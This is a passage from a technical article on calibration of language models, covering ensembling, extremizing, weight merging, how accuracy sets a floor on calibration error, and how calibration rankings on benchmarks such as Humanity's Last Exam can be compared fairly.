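- The *maximum* takes the highest probability that each label received from any prompt, here 95% for A and 60% for B, and rescales them to sum to 1. This gives A 61%.

The maximum usually gave the lowest ECE, and the vote hardly changed the ECE. On a hate speech dataset, for example, the ECE of a fine-tuned model was 0.350 without ensembling, 0.345 with the vote, 0.290 with the mean and 0.239 with the maximum. This order is expected if the model is overconfident, because the maximum lowers confidence the most and the vote discards the predictions that would have lowered confidence. With an underconfident model, the maximum would probably have given the highest ECE.

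Li and colleagues report that self-ensembling reduced the ECE by 43% on average, but this is weak evidence about calibration because at least one of their ECE values is impossibly high. They give Flan-T5 an ECE of 0.907 on SST-2, a sentiment task with two labels, on which it was right 94.7% of the time. With two labels, the confidence in the chosen one is at least 50%, so the gap between confidence and correctness is at most 0.5 for right answers and 1 for wrong ones. The ECE therefore can't exceed 0.947 × 0.5 + 0.053, or 0.53. They must have calculated something else, at least for that dataset.

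### Ten samples or a fitted correction

Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, provide a better test. They asked models for stated probabilities on 1,614 questions from the platforms Metaculus and Polymarket, all resolved between August 2025 and January 2026. They then compared averaging with Platt scaling and isotonic regression, which they fitted to about 1,900 earlier questions. The table gives the ECEs:

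| Model | One forecast | Average of samples | Platt scaling | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 (3 samples) | 0.104 | 0.100 | 0.034 | 0.038 |
| Llama-3.3-70B (10 samples) | 0.119 | 0.099 | 0.051 | 0.043 |
| Qwen3-32B (10 samples) | 0.111 | 0.097 | 0.079 | 0.040 |
| Qwen3-8B (10 samples) | 0.164 | 0.148 | 0.094 | 0.054 |

Averaging helped every model a little, and the fitted corrections helped much more. The reliability diagrams show that the original forecasts were overconfident. Ten samples already remove most of the noise between runs, so most of the remaining overconfidence must be common to all of them. (The single forecasts came from always choosing the most likely token, so they aren't quite a random sample from the same ensemble.)

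For Qwen3-32B, averaging improved the Brier score from 0.158 to 0.143. Platt scaling did about as well, reaching 0.142, and had a lower ECE. Averaging also raised the AUROC from 0.661 to 0.700, which means the model got better at separating events that would happen from those that wouldn't. Platt scaling can't do this, because it keeps the forecasts in the same order. Since the two methods correct different faults, a developer with labelled questions could average first and then fit a correction to the averages.

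The corrections also failed on new questions. On 3,208 questions from a third platform, Kalshi, Platt scaling raised Qwen3-32B's ECE from 0.097 to 0.148, and isotonic regression raised it to 0.141. Averaging needs no labels, so it can't fail this way, but its effect still depends on whether the forecasts are overconfident.

### Extremizing an average

If an average is too close to 50%, one remedy is *extremizing*, which pushes it toward 0% or 100%. A common version multiplies the average log-odds by a number *d* greater than 1:

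$$\ln\frac{\hat p}{1-\hat p}=\frac{d}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}$$

This is Platt scaling of the log-odds average, with no shift toward "yes" or "no". In the example with two clues, a *d* of 2 turns 80% into 94%, which restores perfect calibration. With a base rate of 50% and *n* independent clues, the right value of *d* is *n*, because independent evidence adds up in log-odds. If all the forecasters have the same clue, the right value is 1, and for real forecasters it is somewhere in between. In 2022, Eric Neyman and Tim Roughgarden proposed √3, about 1.73, for cases where nobody knows how much the forecasters' information overlaps.

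Extremizing makes things worse if the forecasts differ by chance. Applying √3 to the means in the two invented examples changes the RMS calibration error as follows:

| Example | Mean | Mean extremized by √3 |
|---|---|---|
| Two calibrated forecasters with separate clues | 0.116 | 0.020 |
| Six random runs | 0.12 | 0.19 |

The √3 correction improved Alur and colleagues' Brier score on the ForecastBench questions from 0.1140 to 0.1076. This is slightly better than the 0.1110 of a group of superforecasters, people with an exceptional forecasting record. The finished system, which also includes the searching supervisor, has the same score, so part of the gain may come from the supervisor. Fitting the correction to Halawi and colleagues' questions instead gave 0.1104, still better than the uncorrected score.

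They attribute this to language models hedging toward 50%, probably because of RLHF. Their two examples are weak evidence. In one, OpenAI's o3 gave a 60% chance that a bond index would rise over a month, and it did rise. But o3 had noted that the index rises in about 61% of months, and a forecaster who gives 60% to such events is well calibrated. In the other, o3 explicitly hedged, but only by one percentage point, lowering its forecast that a swimming record that had stood for 14 years would survive another month from 98% to 97%.

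The theorem on averages provides better evidence for their claim. Averaging ten runs improved the Brier score by about 0.0042, an estimate of *D*. If every run had been calibrated and the base rate was between 30% and 50%, the slope of the averaged forecasts would have been only 1.03 to 1.05, which is far too little underconfidence for a correction as strong as √3 to help. So, unless the correction helped by luck, the individual runs were already underconfident.

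This doesn't show that RLHF was the cause, because the combined forecasts of people, who have had no RLHF, also needed extremizing, as expected if each person knew different things. Alur and colleagues found that the superforecasters' median forecasts needed less extremizing than their own system's, with a best coefficient of 1.72 compared with 2.27.

### Why the same correction failed on GPT-5.1

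Yuan and colleagues, one of whom had also worked on the AIA Forecaster, retested the √3 correction on 1,587 newer ForecastBench questions, where it worsened the Brier score from 0.1517 to 0.1542. The plain mean of ten runs improved the score to 0.1417. They compared each method with their own, a fine-tuned model that reconciles related forecasts, but didn't test whether the correction's 0.0025 increase in Brier score could be due to chance. Still, the correction clearly produced no gain like the one with o3.

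One difference is the input to the correction, which seems to have been a single run of GPT-5.1 in one case and the ten-run mean of o3 in the other. An appendix describes the GPT-5.1 input as an ensemble mean, but the starting score of 0.1517 belongs to a single run, and the formula in the method description also uses the single-run forecast. Near 50%, multiplying the log-odds by √3 moves forecasts apart by the same factor, so it triples the squared noise. Judging by how much averaging helped, a single run of GPT-5.1 had squared noise of about 0.011, and the ten-run mean of o3 had roughly a twentieth of that.

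Tripling the noise in a single run would worsen its Brier score by 0.022. The actual effect must be smaller, because the correction squeezes together forecasts that are close to 0% or 100%. But the results for o3 and GPT-5.1 are only 0.009 apart, so noise could explain the whole difference.

The models may also have been miscalibrated in different ways. Murphy found no clear overall gain from Platt scaling with Gemini 3.1 Pro, but found small gains with Kimi K2.5 in preliminary tests. The forecasts that Dai and colleagues collected were overconfident, so extremizing would have made them worse. GPT-5.1's forecasts may also have leaned toward "yes", since moving all of them slightly toward zero improved the Brier score to 0.1498. Extremizing doesn't correct such a lean, and it makes the lean worse for forecasts above 50%.

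The prompt is a less likely explanation. Yuan and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that the scoring would penalize overconfidence, which should have made it more cautious and therefore increased its gain from extremizing.

Applying √3 to the ten-run mean of GPT-5.1 would separate these explanations. A better score would mean noise was the problem, while a worse one would mean GPT-5.1 doesn't hedge as o3 did. Until this is tested, √3 is a risky default for a new model, and fitting the coefficient to resolved questions, with values below 1 allowed, is safer.

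### Averaging weights

It's also possible to average the models themselves. A model's *weights* are the numbers that training adjusts, and post-training starts from the pretrained weights, so the two versions of a model have the same structure. *Weight interpolation*, also called model merging, mixes them:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}}=(1-\lambda)\,\theta_{\text{pretrained}}+\lambda\,\theta_{\text{post-trained}}$$

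A λ of 0 gives the pretrained model and a λ of 1 gives the post-trained one. The result is a single model that takes no more compute to run than either of the original two, and making it requires no training.

Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, used it to recover calibration that post-training had damaged. They first measured the damage on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU:

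| Model | ECE, pretrained | ECE, post-trained | Accuracy, pretrained | Accuracy, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.02 | 0.64 | 27.9% | 29.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.02 | 0.53 | 42.4% | 39.8% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.04 | 0.48 | 49.4% | 47.8% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.06 | 0.33 | 28.7% | 28.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.06 | 0.45 | 43.6% | 43.1% |

Accuracy changed by less than three points in every row, but the ECE at least quintupled because the models became more confident. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the Gemma family's average confidence rose from around 40% to over 90%. OpenAI had found a milder form of the same pattern in GPT-4.

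For the merged models, they mainly used a version of the formula that follows an arc between the two sets of weights instead of a straight line, though the straight line gave similar results. The merged versions of Llama-3.1-8B had much lower ECEs than the post-trained model:

| Test | Accuracy, pretrained | Accuracy and ECE, post-trained | Accuracy and ECE, merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBH, hard reasoning tasks (λ = 0.9) | 46.5% | 50.7%, 0.198 | 51.0%, 0.074 |
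| GPQA (λ = 0.7) | 31.5% | 29.1%, 0.320 | 33.0%, 0.065 |

The gains in accuracy are less certain than the gains in calibration. Hu and colleagues tried a range of λ values and highlighted the best ones, and the highest of several noisy accuracies is usually partly luck. They also measured the gain against the post-trained model, which was sometimes the less accurate of the two models being merged. On MMLU-Pro, the merged Gemma-3-12B and 27B models scored more than four points higher than their post-trained versions, but 2.6 and 1.6 of those points, respectively, only recovered accuracy lost in post-training. The larger Gemma models did best with a λ of about 0.4 to 0.5 on MMLU-Pro and GPQA, and Hu and colleagues suggest 0.5 as a default, which would avoid choosing λ separately for each test.

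On BBH, merging weights reduced the post-trained Llama's calibration error much more than averaging the two models' raw scores would have. The post-trained model's average confidence was about 70%, judging by its accuracy and ECE. Mixing in a tenth of the pretrained model's log-odds would lower this only to about 68% and leave the ECE near 0.17, but the merged model's ECE was 0.074. A network's output doesn't change in proportion to its weights, and a small step back toward the pretrained weights evidently removed much of the excess confidence. Hu and colleagues offer a geometric explanation, that all the models on the path between related sets of weights can perform well, but they have no formal theory of why a merged model should outperform both original models.

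Moving the merged weights toward the pretrained model weakens instruction following and makes toxic output more common, although no merged model was less safe than the pretrained one. Merging also requires both sets of weights, which outside users of most commercial models don't have. When overconfidence is the only problem, temperature scaling with labels is an alternative, but it can't raise accuracy. *EpiCaR* (2026) compares weight interpolation with its own method, which trains a model directly for calibration.

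## Whether calibration errors of different models can be compared

Fine-tuning and merging usually change a model's accuracy as well as its confidence. A change in accuracy changes the calibration error even if the model's confidence stays the same. A comparison of two calibration errors can therefore favour the more accurate model without showing that its confidence is a better guide to which of its answers are correct.

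### A floor set by accuracy

Take each bin's mean confidence minus its share of correct answers, so that overconfident bins have positive gaps and underconfident bins negative ones. The average of these gaps, weighted by bin size, is the model's overall mean confidence $\bar f$ minus its overall accuracy $a$. The mean of the squared gaps is again the square of their mean plus their variance, so

$$(\text{RMS calibration error})^2=(\bar f-a)^2+\text{Var}(\text{gaps})$$

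The variance can't be negative, so the RMS calibration error is at least the difference between mean confidence and accuracy, whatever the bins. ECE has the same floor. For a model whose mean confidence is 90%, the floor depends only on accuracy:

| Accuracy | Lowest possible RMS calibration error |
|---|---|
| 8% | 0.82 |
| 25% | 0.65 |
| 61% | 0.29 |
| 90% | 0 |

If a model states 90% for every answer, its calibration error equals this floor, the gap between its mean confidence and its accuracy. When its accuracy rises from 8% to 61%, its error falls from 0.82 to 0.29, although its confidence still doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. RLVR lowered the ECE on HotpotQA in much the same way. Harder questions raise such a model's error by lowering its accuracy. For an underconfident model, higher accuracy makes the error worse. With a mean confidence of 40%, the floor rises from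 0 to 0.21 as accuracy goes from 40% to 61%.

### Humanity's Last Exam

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti et al., 2025) presents a benchmark of very difficult academic questions (2,500 in the final set), which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI built with nearly 1,000 outside experts. Each model states its confidence in each answer, and the maintainers publish an RMS calibration error alongside the accuracy. When the benchmark first came out, the models had accuracies below 10% and calibration errors above 80%, according to the maintainers' leaderboard (Scale Labs, *Humanity's Last Exam*). A model with 90% mean confidence and under 10% accuracy must have an error above 80%, so these early figures mostly reflect models that were very confident and nearly always wrong.

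Accuracy has risen a lot since then. The table shows some of the leaderboard's figures as of 24 November 2026. Wikipedia's article *Humanity's Last Exam* names the models behind most of them. The last column is the accuracy plus the error, which is the highest mean confidence that the floor allows.

| Model | Accuracy | RMS calibration error | Highest possible mean confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nova Pro | 4.4% | 80% | 84% |
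| GLM 4.5 | 8.3% | 79% | 87% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4% | 67% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.2% | 47% | 83% |
| Muse Spark | 40.6% | 50% | 91% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3% | 38% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.4% | 51% | 97% |
| Second place | 46.5% | 20% | 67% |
| First place | 54.8% | 39% | 94% |

The calibration errors fall by about half from the top of the table to the bottom, but the last column has no such trend. All of these models except the second-placed one could have a mean confidence between 80% and 97%. The pattern is similar across the whole leaderboard, where all 22 models with accuracies under 10% have errors of at least 69%, and the 11 models with accuracies above 30% and a listed error have errors between 20% and 57%. Higher accuracy with unchanged confidence would produce most of that difference.

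The second-placed model is the exception. It is as accurate as Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, but its calibration error is 31 points lower, so accuracy can't explain the difference. If Gemini is overconfident in every bin, the gaps between its confidence and accuracy are all between 0 and 1. Squaring such a gap makes it smaller, so the mean gap is at least the mean squared gap, which is 0.51², or 0.26. That puts Gemini's mean confidence between 72% and 97%, while the other model's is at most 67%, so the second-placed model does express more doubt.

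In an older version of the same leaderboard, Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam*, last updated on 7 August 2025, one model had an accuracy of 21.6% and a calibration error of 72%, while another had an accuracy of 20.3% and an error of 34%. The leader then had an accuracy of 25.3% and an error of 50%. By November 2026 the top accuracy was 29 points higher, but the leader's error was only 11 points lower. So the newer leader either states higher confidence on average than the older one, or its gaps between confidence and accuracy vary more from bin to bin.

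A lower error means that the model's stated confidence is closer to how often it is right on these questions, which is useful to anyone who reads those numbers. It doesn't show that the model has become more cautious, which would require comparing mean confidence, or that its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, which the AUROC measures.

The organisers' method of choosing questions also raises the calibration errors. They considered a question only if several leading models got it wrong or, for multiple-choice questions, did no better than chance. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives 80% confidence to 1,000 answers, of which 200 are wrong. On a test of only those 200 questions, its error would be 0.80. Only 13,000 of more than 70,000 submissions passed the filter, so the models probably did much better on the submissions as a whole. Scale Labs calls the early errors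 "strong evidence for confabulation/hallucination", but for the models used in the filtering, an unknown part of the error comes from the filter. The filter affects later models less, to the extent that they make different mistakes.

Faulty answer keys matter more as models become more accurate. An earlier version of the Wikipedia article *Humanity's Last Exam* reports that the research organisation FutureHouse estimated in 2025 that around 30% of the answers to the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong. If 10% of the answers in a test's key are wrong, a calibrated model that gives 90% confidence to each of its answers will be marked right about 81% of the time and will seem overconfident by nine percentage points.

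Scale Labs now also tests models on HLE-Diamond, a refined subset of 1,000 questions. On 22 October 2026, Scale Labs' *Leaderboards*, an overview of the company's benchmarks, listed a top accuracy of 60.6% on this subset. The overview lists only accuracy, but a model with that accuracy and a mean confidence of 90% would have a calibration error of at least 0.29.

### Matching accuracy before comparing

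In June 2026, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, proposed comparing models only after making their accuracy equal. They start from a model that gives the same confidence *q* to every answer. Its ECE is |*a* − *q*| and its Brier score is *q*² + *a*(1 − 2*q*), so when *q* is above 50%, a more accurate model gets a better Brier score without changing its confidence. In their own tests, larger differences in accuracy went with larger differences in ECE, with a correlation of −0.67. They match accuracy in three ways:

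- *Instance-aligned* comparison keeps only the questions that both models got right or both got wrong. This typically leaves 78% of the questions.
- *Distribution-aligned* comparison keeps every question but reweights one model's answers. If model A is right 80% of the time and model B 50%, each of A's right answers counts 0.625 times and each wrong one 2.5 times, which brings A's accuracy down to 50%.
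- *Candidate-aligned* comparison puts both models' answers into a shared pool, and each model states how likely every answer in the pool is to be right.

They compared small models with large ones (Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 and GPT-OSS), and the same models with and without reasoning before they answer (Qwen3 and GPT-OSS), using five sets of questions and three measures of confidence. The model with the lower ordinary ECE also came out ahead under all three methods in only 28% of 120 comparisons. With stated confidence, reweighting reversed 53% of the ECE rankings of small and large models. When models were compared with and without reasoning, the reversal rate reached 65% in the setting with sampled frequencies and the shared pool. Rankings were steadier on MMLU-Pro, where half held under all three methods. Sampling noise probably explains some of the reversals but not most, since a typical reversal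 held up in 92% of random resamples of the questions.

These results show that many published rankings depend on accuracy, but not that the new rankings are right, because two of the methods can make a calibrated model look miscalibrated. Suppose model A gives 80% to every answer and is right 80% of the time, while model B gives 60% and is right half the time. A is perfectly calibrated and B has an ECE of 0.10. After reweighting, A's accuracy is 50% but its confidence is still 80%, so its ECE is 0.30 and B ranks higher, even though A's higher confidence was justified. Keeping only the questions on which the models did equally well has a similar problem. Both methods select or reweight answers by whether they were right, as the filter for Humanity's Last Exam did.

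The shared pool avoids this because every answer counts equally, right or wrong. But it measures how well a model judges a mixture of its own and another model's answers, while a user mainly wants to know how well it judges its own. Yang and colleagues recommend reweighting as the default and treat the shared pool as a diagnostic. The example of A and B is a reason to prefer the shared pool for deciding which model is better calibrated. Reweighting is still a good way to see how much of an advantage in calibration depends on accuracy.

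### The same models, read in different ways

Even at equal accuracy, a ranking can depend on where the probabilities come from. In 2023, Tian and colleagues compared sampled frequencies with stated probabilities in five models that had been through RLHF. They drew ten replies per question for the sampled frequencies. For the stated probabilities, they asked for either one guess or four guesses, each with its own probability, and used the guess with the highest. These are the ECEs on 1,000 questions from SciQ, a set of science exam questions:

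| Model | Sampled frequency | Stated, one guess | Stated, four guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.256 | 0.234 | 0.065 |
| GPT-4 | 0.219 | 0.201 | 0.056 |
| Claude 1 | 0.216 | 0.265 | 0.151 |
| Claude 2 | 0.181 | 0.204 | 0.048 |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat | 0.266 | 0.196 | 0.105 |

Llama has the highest error by sampled frequency and the lowest when it states a probability for one guess. With four guesses, it drops to fourth. The columns cover the same models and differ only in the method of getting a probability from them.

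When the models gave one guess, their stated probabilities were better calibrated than sampled frequencies for three of the five models on SciQ and for all five on TriviaQA. Asking for four guesses helped every model on SciQ. Tian and colleagues took this idea from the finding in psychology that people become less overconfident when they consider alternatives. Having the models reason before answering didn't improve the stated probabilities.

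This study can't show that RLHF leaves stated confidence intact, though some readers take it as evidence of that. Most of these models were available only in their post-trained form, so there was no earlier version to test.

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested the pretrained and post-trained versions of six models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. They showed each version all four options of each MMLU question, one at a time. For each option, they recorded the probability of "True", a stated percentage, and a rating from "very low" to "very high", which they converted to a number. Every model judged the same answers, exactly a quarter of which were right, so differences in accuracy couldn't affect the results. The post-trained version had the higher ECE in all 18 comparisons.

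They found the same with the token probabilities of the option letters. The average ECE was 0.06 for the pretrained models and 0.22 for the post-trained ones in their usual chat format. With the same plain prompt as the pretrained models, the post-trained ones still averaged 0.19, so the chat format explains only a small part of the difference.

But the pretrained models were calibrated on only some of these measures. Gemma-3-4B had an ECE of 0.02 when the researchers used its probability of "True", and 0.46 when they asked it for a percentage.

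### Whose answer it is

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues then changed only where the answer appeared in the conversation, so that either the model seemed to have given it or the user suggested it. The post-trained models were more confident in answers that appeared as their own, by an average of 16 points when confidence was measured by the probability of "True", 18 points when measured by percentages and 27 points when measured by words. The models would never have chosen most of these answers, so their confidence rose because of the presentation rather than any earlier reasoning in favour of the answer.

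Moving the answer to the user's turn lowered the average ECE by 0.10, 0.18 and 0.26 on the three measures. The researchers recommend it as a cheap way to reduce overconfidence, since it needs no training. It may also change the comparison with the pretrained models. Subtracting the improvement from each post-trained model's ECE gives these results for Qwen3-30B:

| Measure | Pretrained | Post-trained, own answer | Post-trained, user's answer |
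|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "True" | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| Stated percentage | 0.40 | 0.68 | 0.33 |
| Words | 0.36 | 0.57 | 0.13 |

The post-trained model is now better calibrated than the pretrained one on two of the three measures, and the same is true in 9 of the 18 comparisons across all six models. This calculation assumes that the earlier chat results came from prompts that presented the answer as the model's own. The paper's confidence and ECE figures fit that assumption closely, but the researchers say only that the gap narrows.

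It isn't obvious which prompt is fair. A pretrained model has no conversational turns of its own, so nothing it reads counts as its own answer in the way it does for a chatbot. The own-answer prompt is the relevant one for judging how far to trust a chatbot's account of its own answers. But a prompt that inflates confidence makes it look as if post-training destroyed more information about which answers are right than it did.

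### What a fair comparison holds fixed

To find out how fine-tuning changed a model's calibration, researchers have to keep everything except the training the same, which is difficult.

Calibration errors can be compared only if the models answered the same questions, and a shared benchmark name doesn't guarantee this. Artificial Analysis, a company that evaluates models, uses only the 2,158 text-only questions from Humanity's Last Exam. The Center for AI Safety has released a separate version, HLE-Rolling, in which some harder questions have replaced easy ones. Even models on the same leaderboard can be tested on different questions. Kimi K2.5's accuracy on the Scale leaderboard has a margin of error of 1.81 points, which fits a test of about 2,160 questions, while all 2,500 would give 1.68, so it was probably tested on text alone. The second-placed model's margin of 2.00 points suggests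 about 2,390 questions, though the missing ones couldn't account for a 31-point difference in calibration error.

Calibration errors of different models can be compared only if the probabilities come from the same source, with the same prompt and sampling settings. Tian and colleagues used each company's default settings, so the Claude models sampled only from the most likely tokens that together had 70% of the probability, while the other models sampled from all tokens. Restricting sampling this way tends to raise the sampled frequency of a model's most common answer. If the model judges an answer, that answer should appear in the same place in the conversation each time. If a second model grades the answers, it should be the same one each time.

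Researchers should also use the same kind of bins and the same number of predictions, because sampling noise raises the measured error and wide bins can hide some of the error. They can use a *paired bootstrap* to check whether a difference could be due to chance. They draw questions at random from the test, with repeats allowed, and compute both models' calibration errors on each draw. If the same model comes out ahead in nearly all of 1,000 draws, the choice of questions is unlikely to explain the difference. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested their 18 ECE differences this way, and 15 were significant.

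Retrieval has to stay the same too, because it raises accuracy and so lowers the minimum calibration error of an overconfident model. On a public benchmark, it may find the answers themselves. Zoom AI's *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools* notes that search engines have indexed copies of the questions, and marks the systems whose developers mention filtering them out. Retrieval also complicates comparisons of forecasting systems, though less obviously. The 2024 system of Halawi and colleagues added news retrieval, fine-tuning and ensembling together, and they published no calibration errors for the steps in between.

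Accuracy is the only factor researchers can't hold fixed, since fine-tuning is usually meant to change it. They can report mean confidence and accuracy alongside each calibration error to show how much of the error is uniform overconfidence. Having both versions of a model judge the same set of answers, as in the MMLU experiment, removes the problem, but it tests their judgment of given answers rather than their confidence in answers they wrote.

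### Calibration as a standard result

In September 2026, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense argued that calibration should appear beside the main score in every benchmark result and on every major leaderboard. They also want reviewers to treat a missing calibration score as a flaw in the method, like leaving out basic training settings. They argue that this is practical because the usual measures need only a confidence and a judgment of right or wrong for each answer. Benchmarks already record whether answers are right, and researchers can ask for a confidence on almost any task, so only a convention is missing. The exception is long free-form answers, and they want research on those to continue in parallel without delaying calibration reporting elsewhere.

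They also argue that overconfidence harms research. Many researchers use one language model to grade another, which biases the rankings if the grader is confidently wrong, or train new models on text that a model wrote, which teaches them any confident errors in that text. They add that most benchmarks give "I don't know" a zero, the same as a wrong answer, so a developer who trains for a high score rewards guessing.

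Humanity's Last Exam shows that a leaderboard can include a column for calibration error, but also that the column is easily left blank. The November leaderboard lists an accuracy of 46.1% for Claude Sonnet 5.5 but doesn't report its calibration error.

A calibration column alone would also make more accurate models look better calibrated, for the reasons above. Adding mean confidence would take no extra testing, because the numbers are already needed to compute the calibration error. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense also ask evaluators to state where the confidence scores come from, and they warn that researchers rarely justify their choice of bins.
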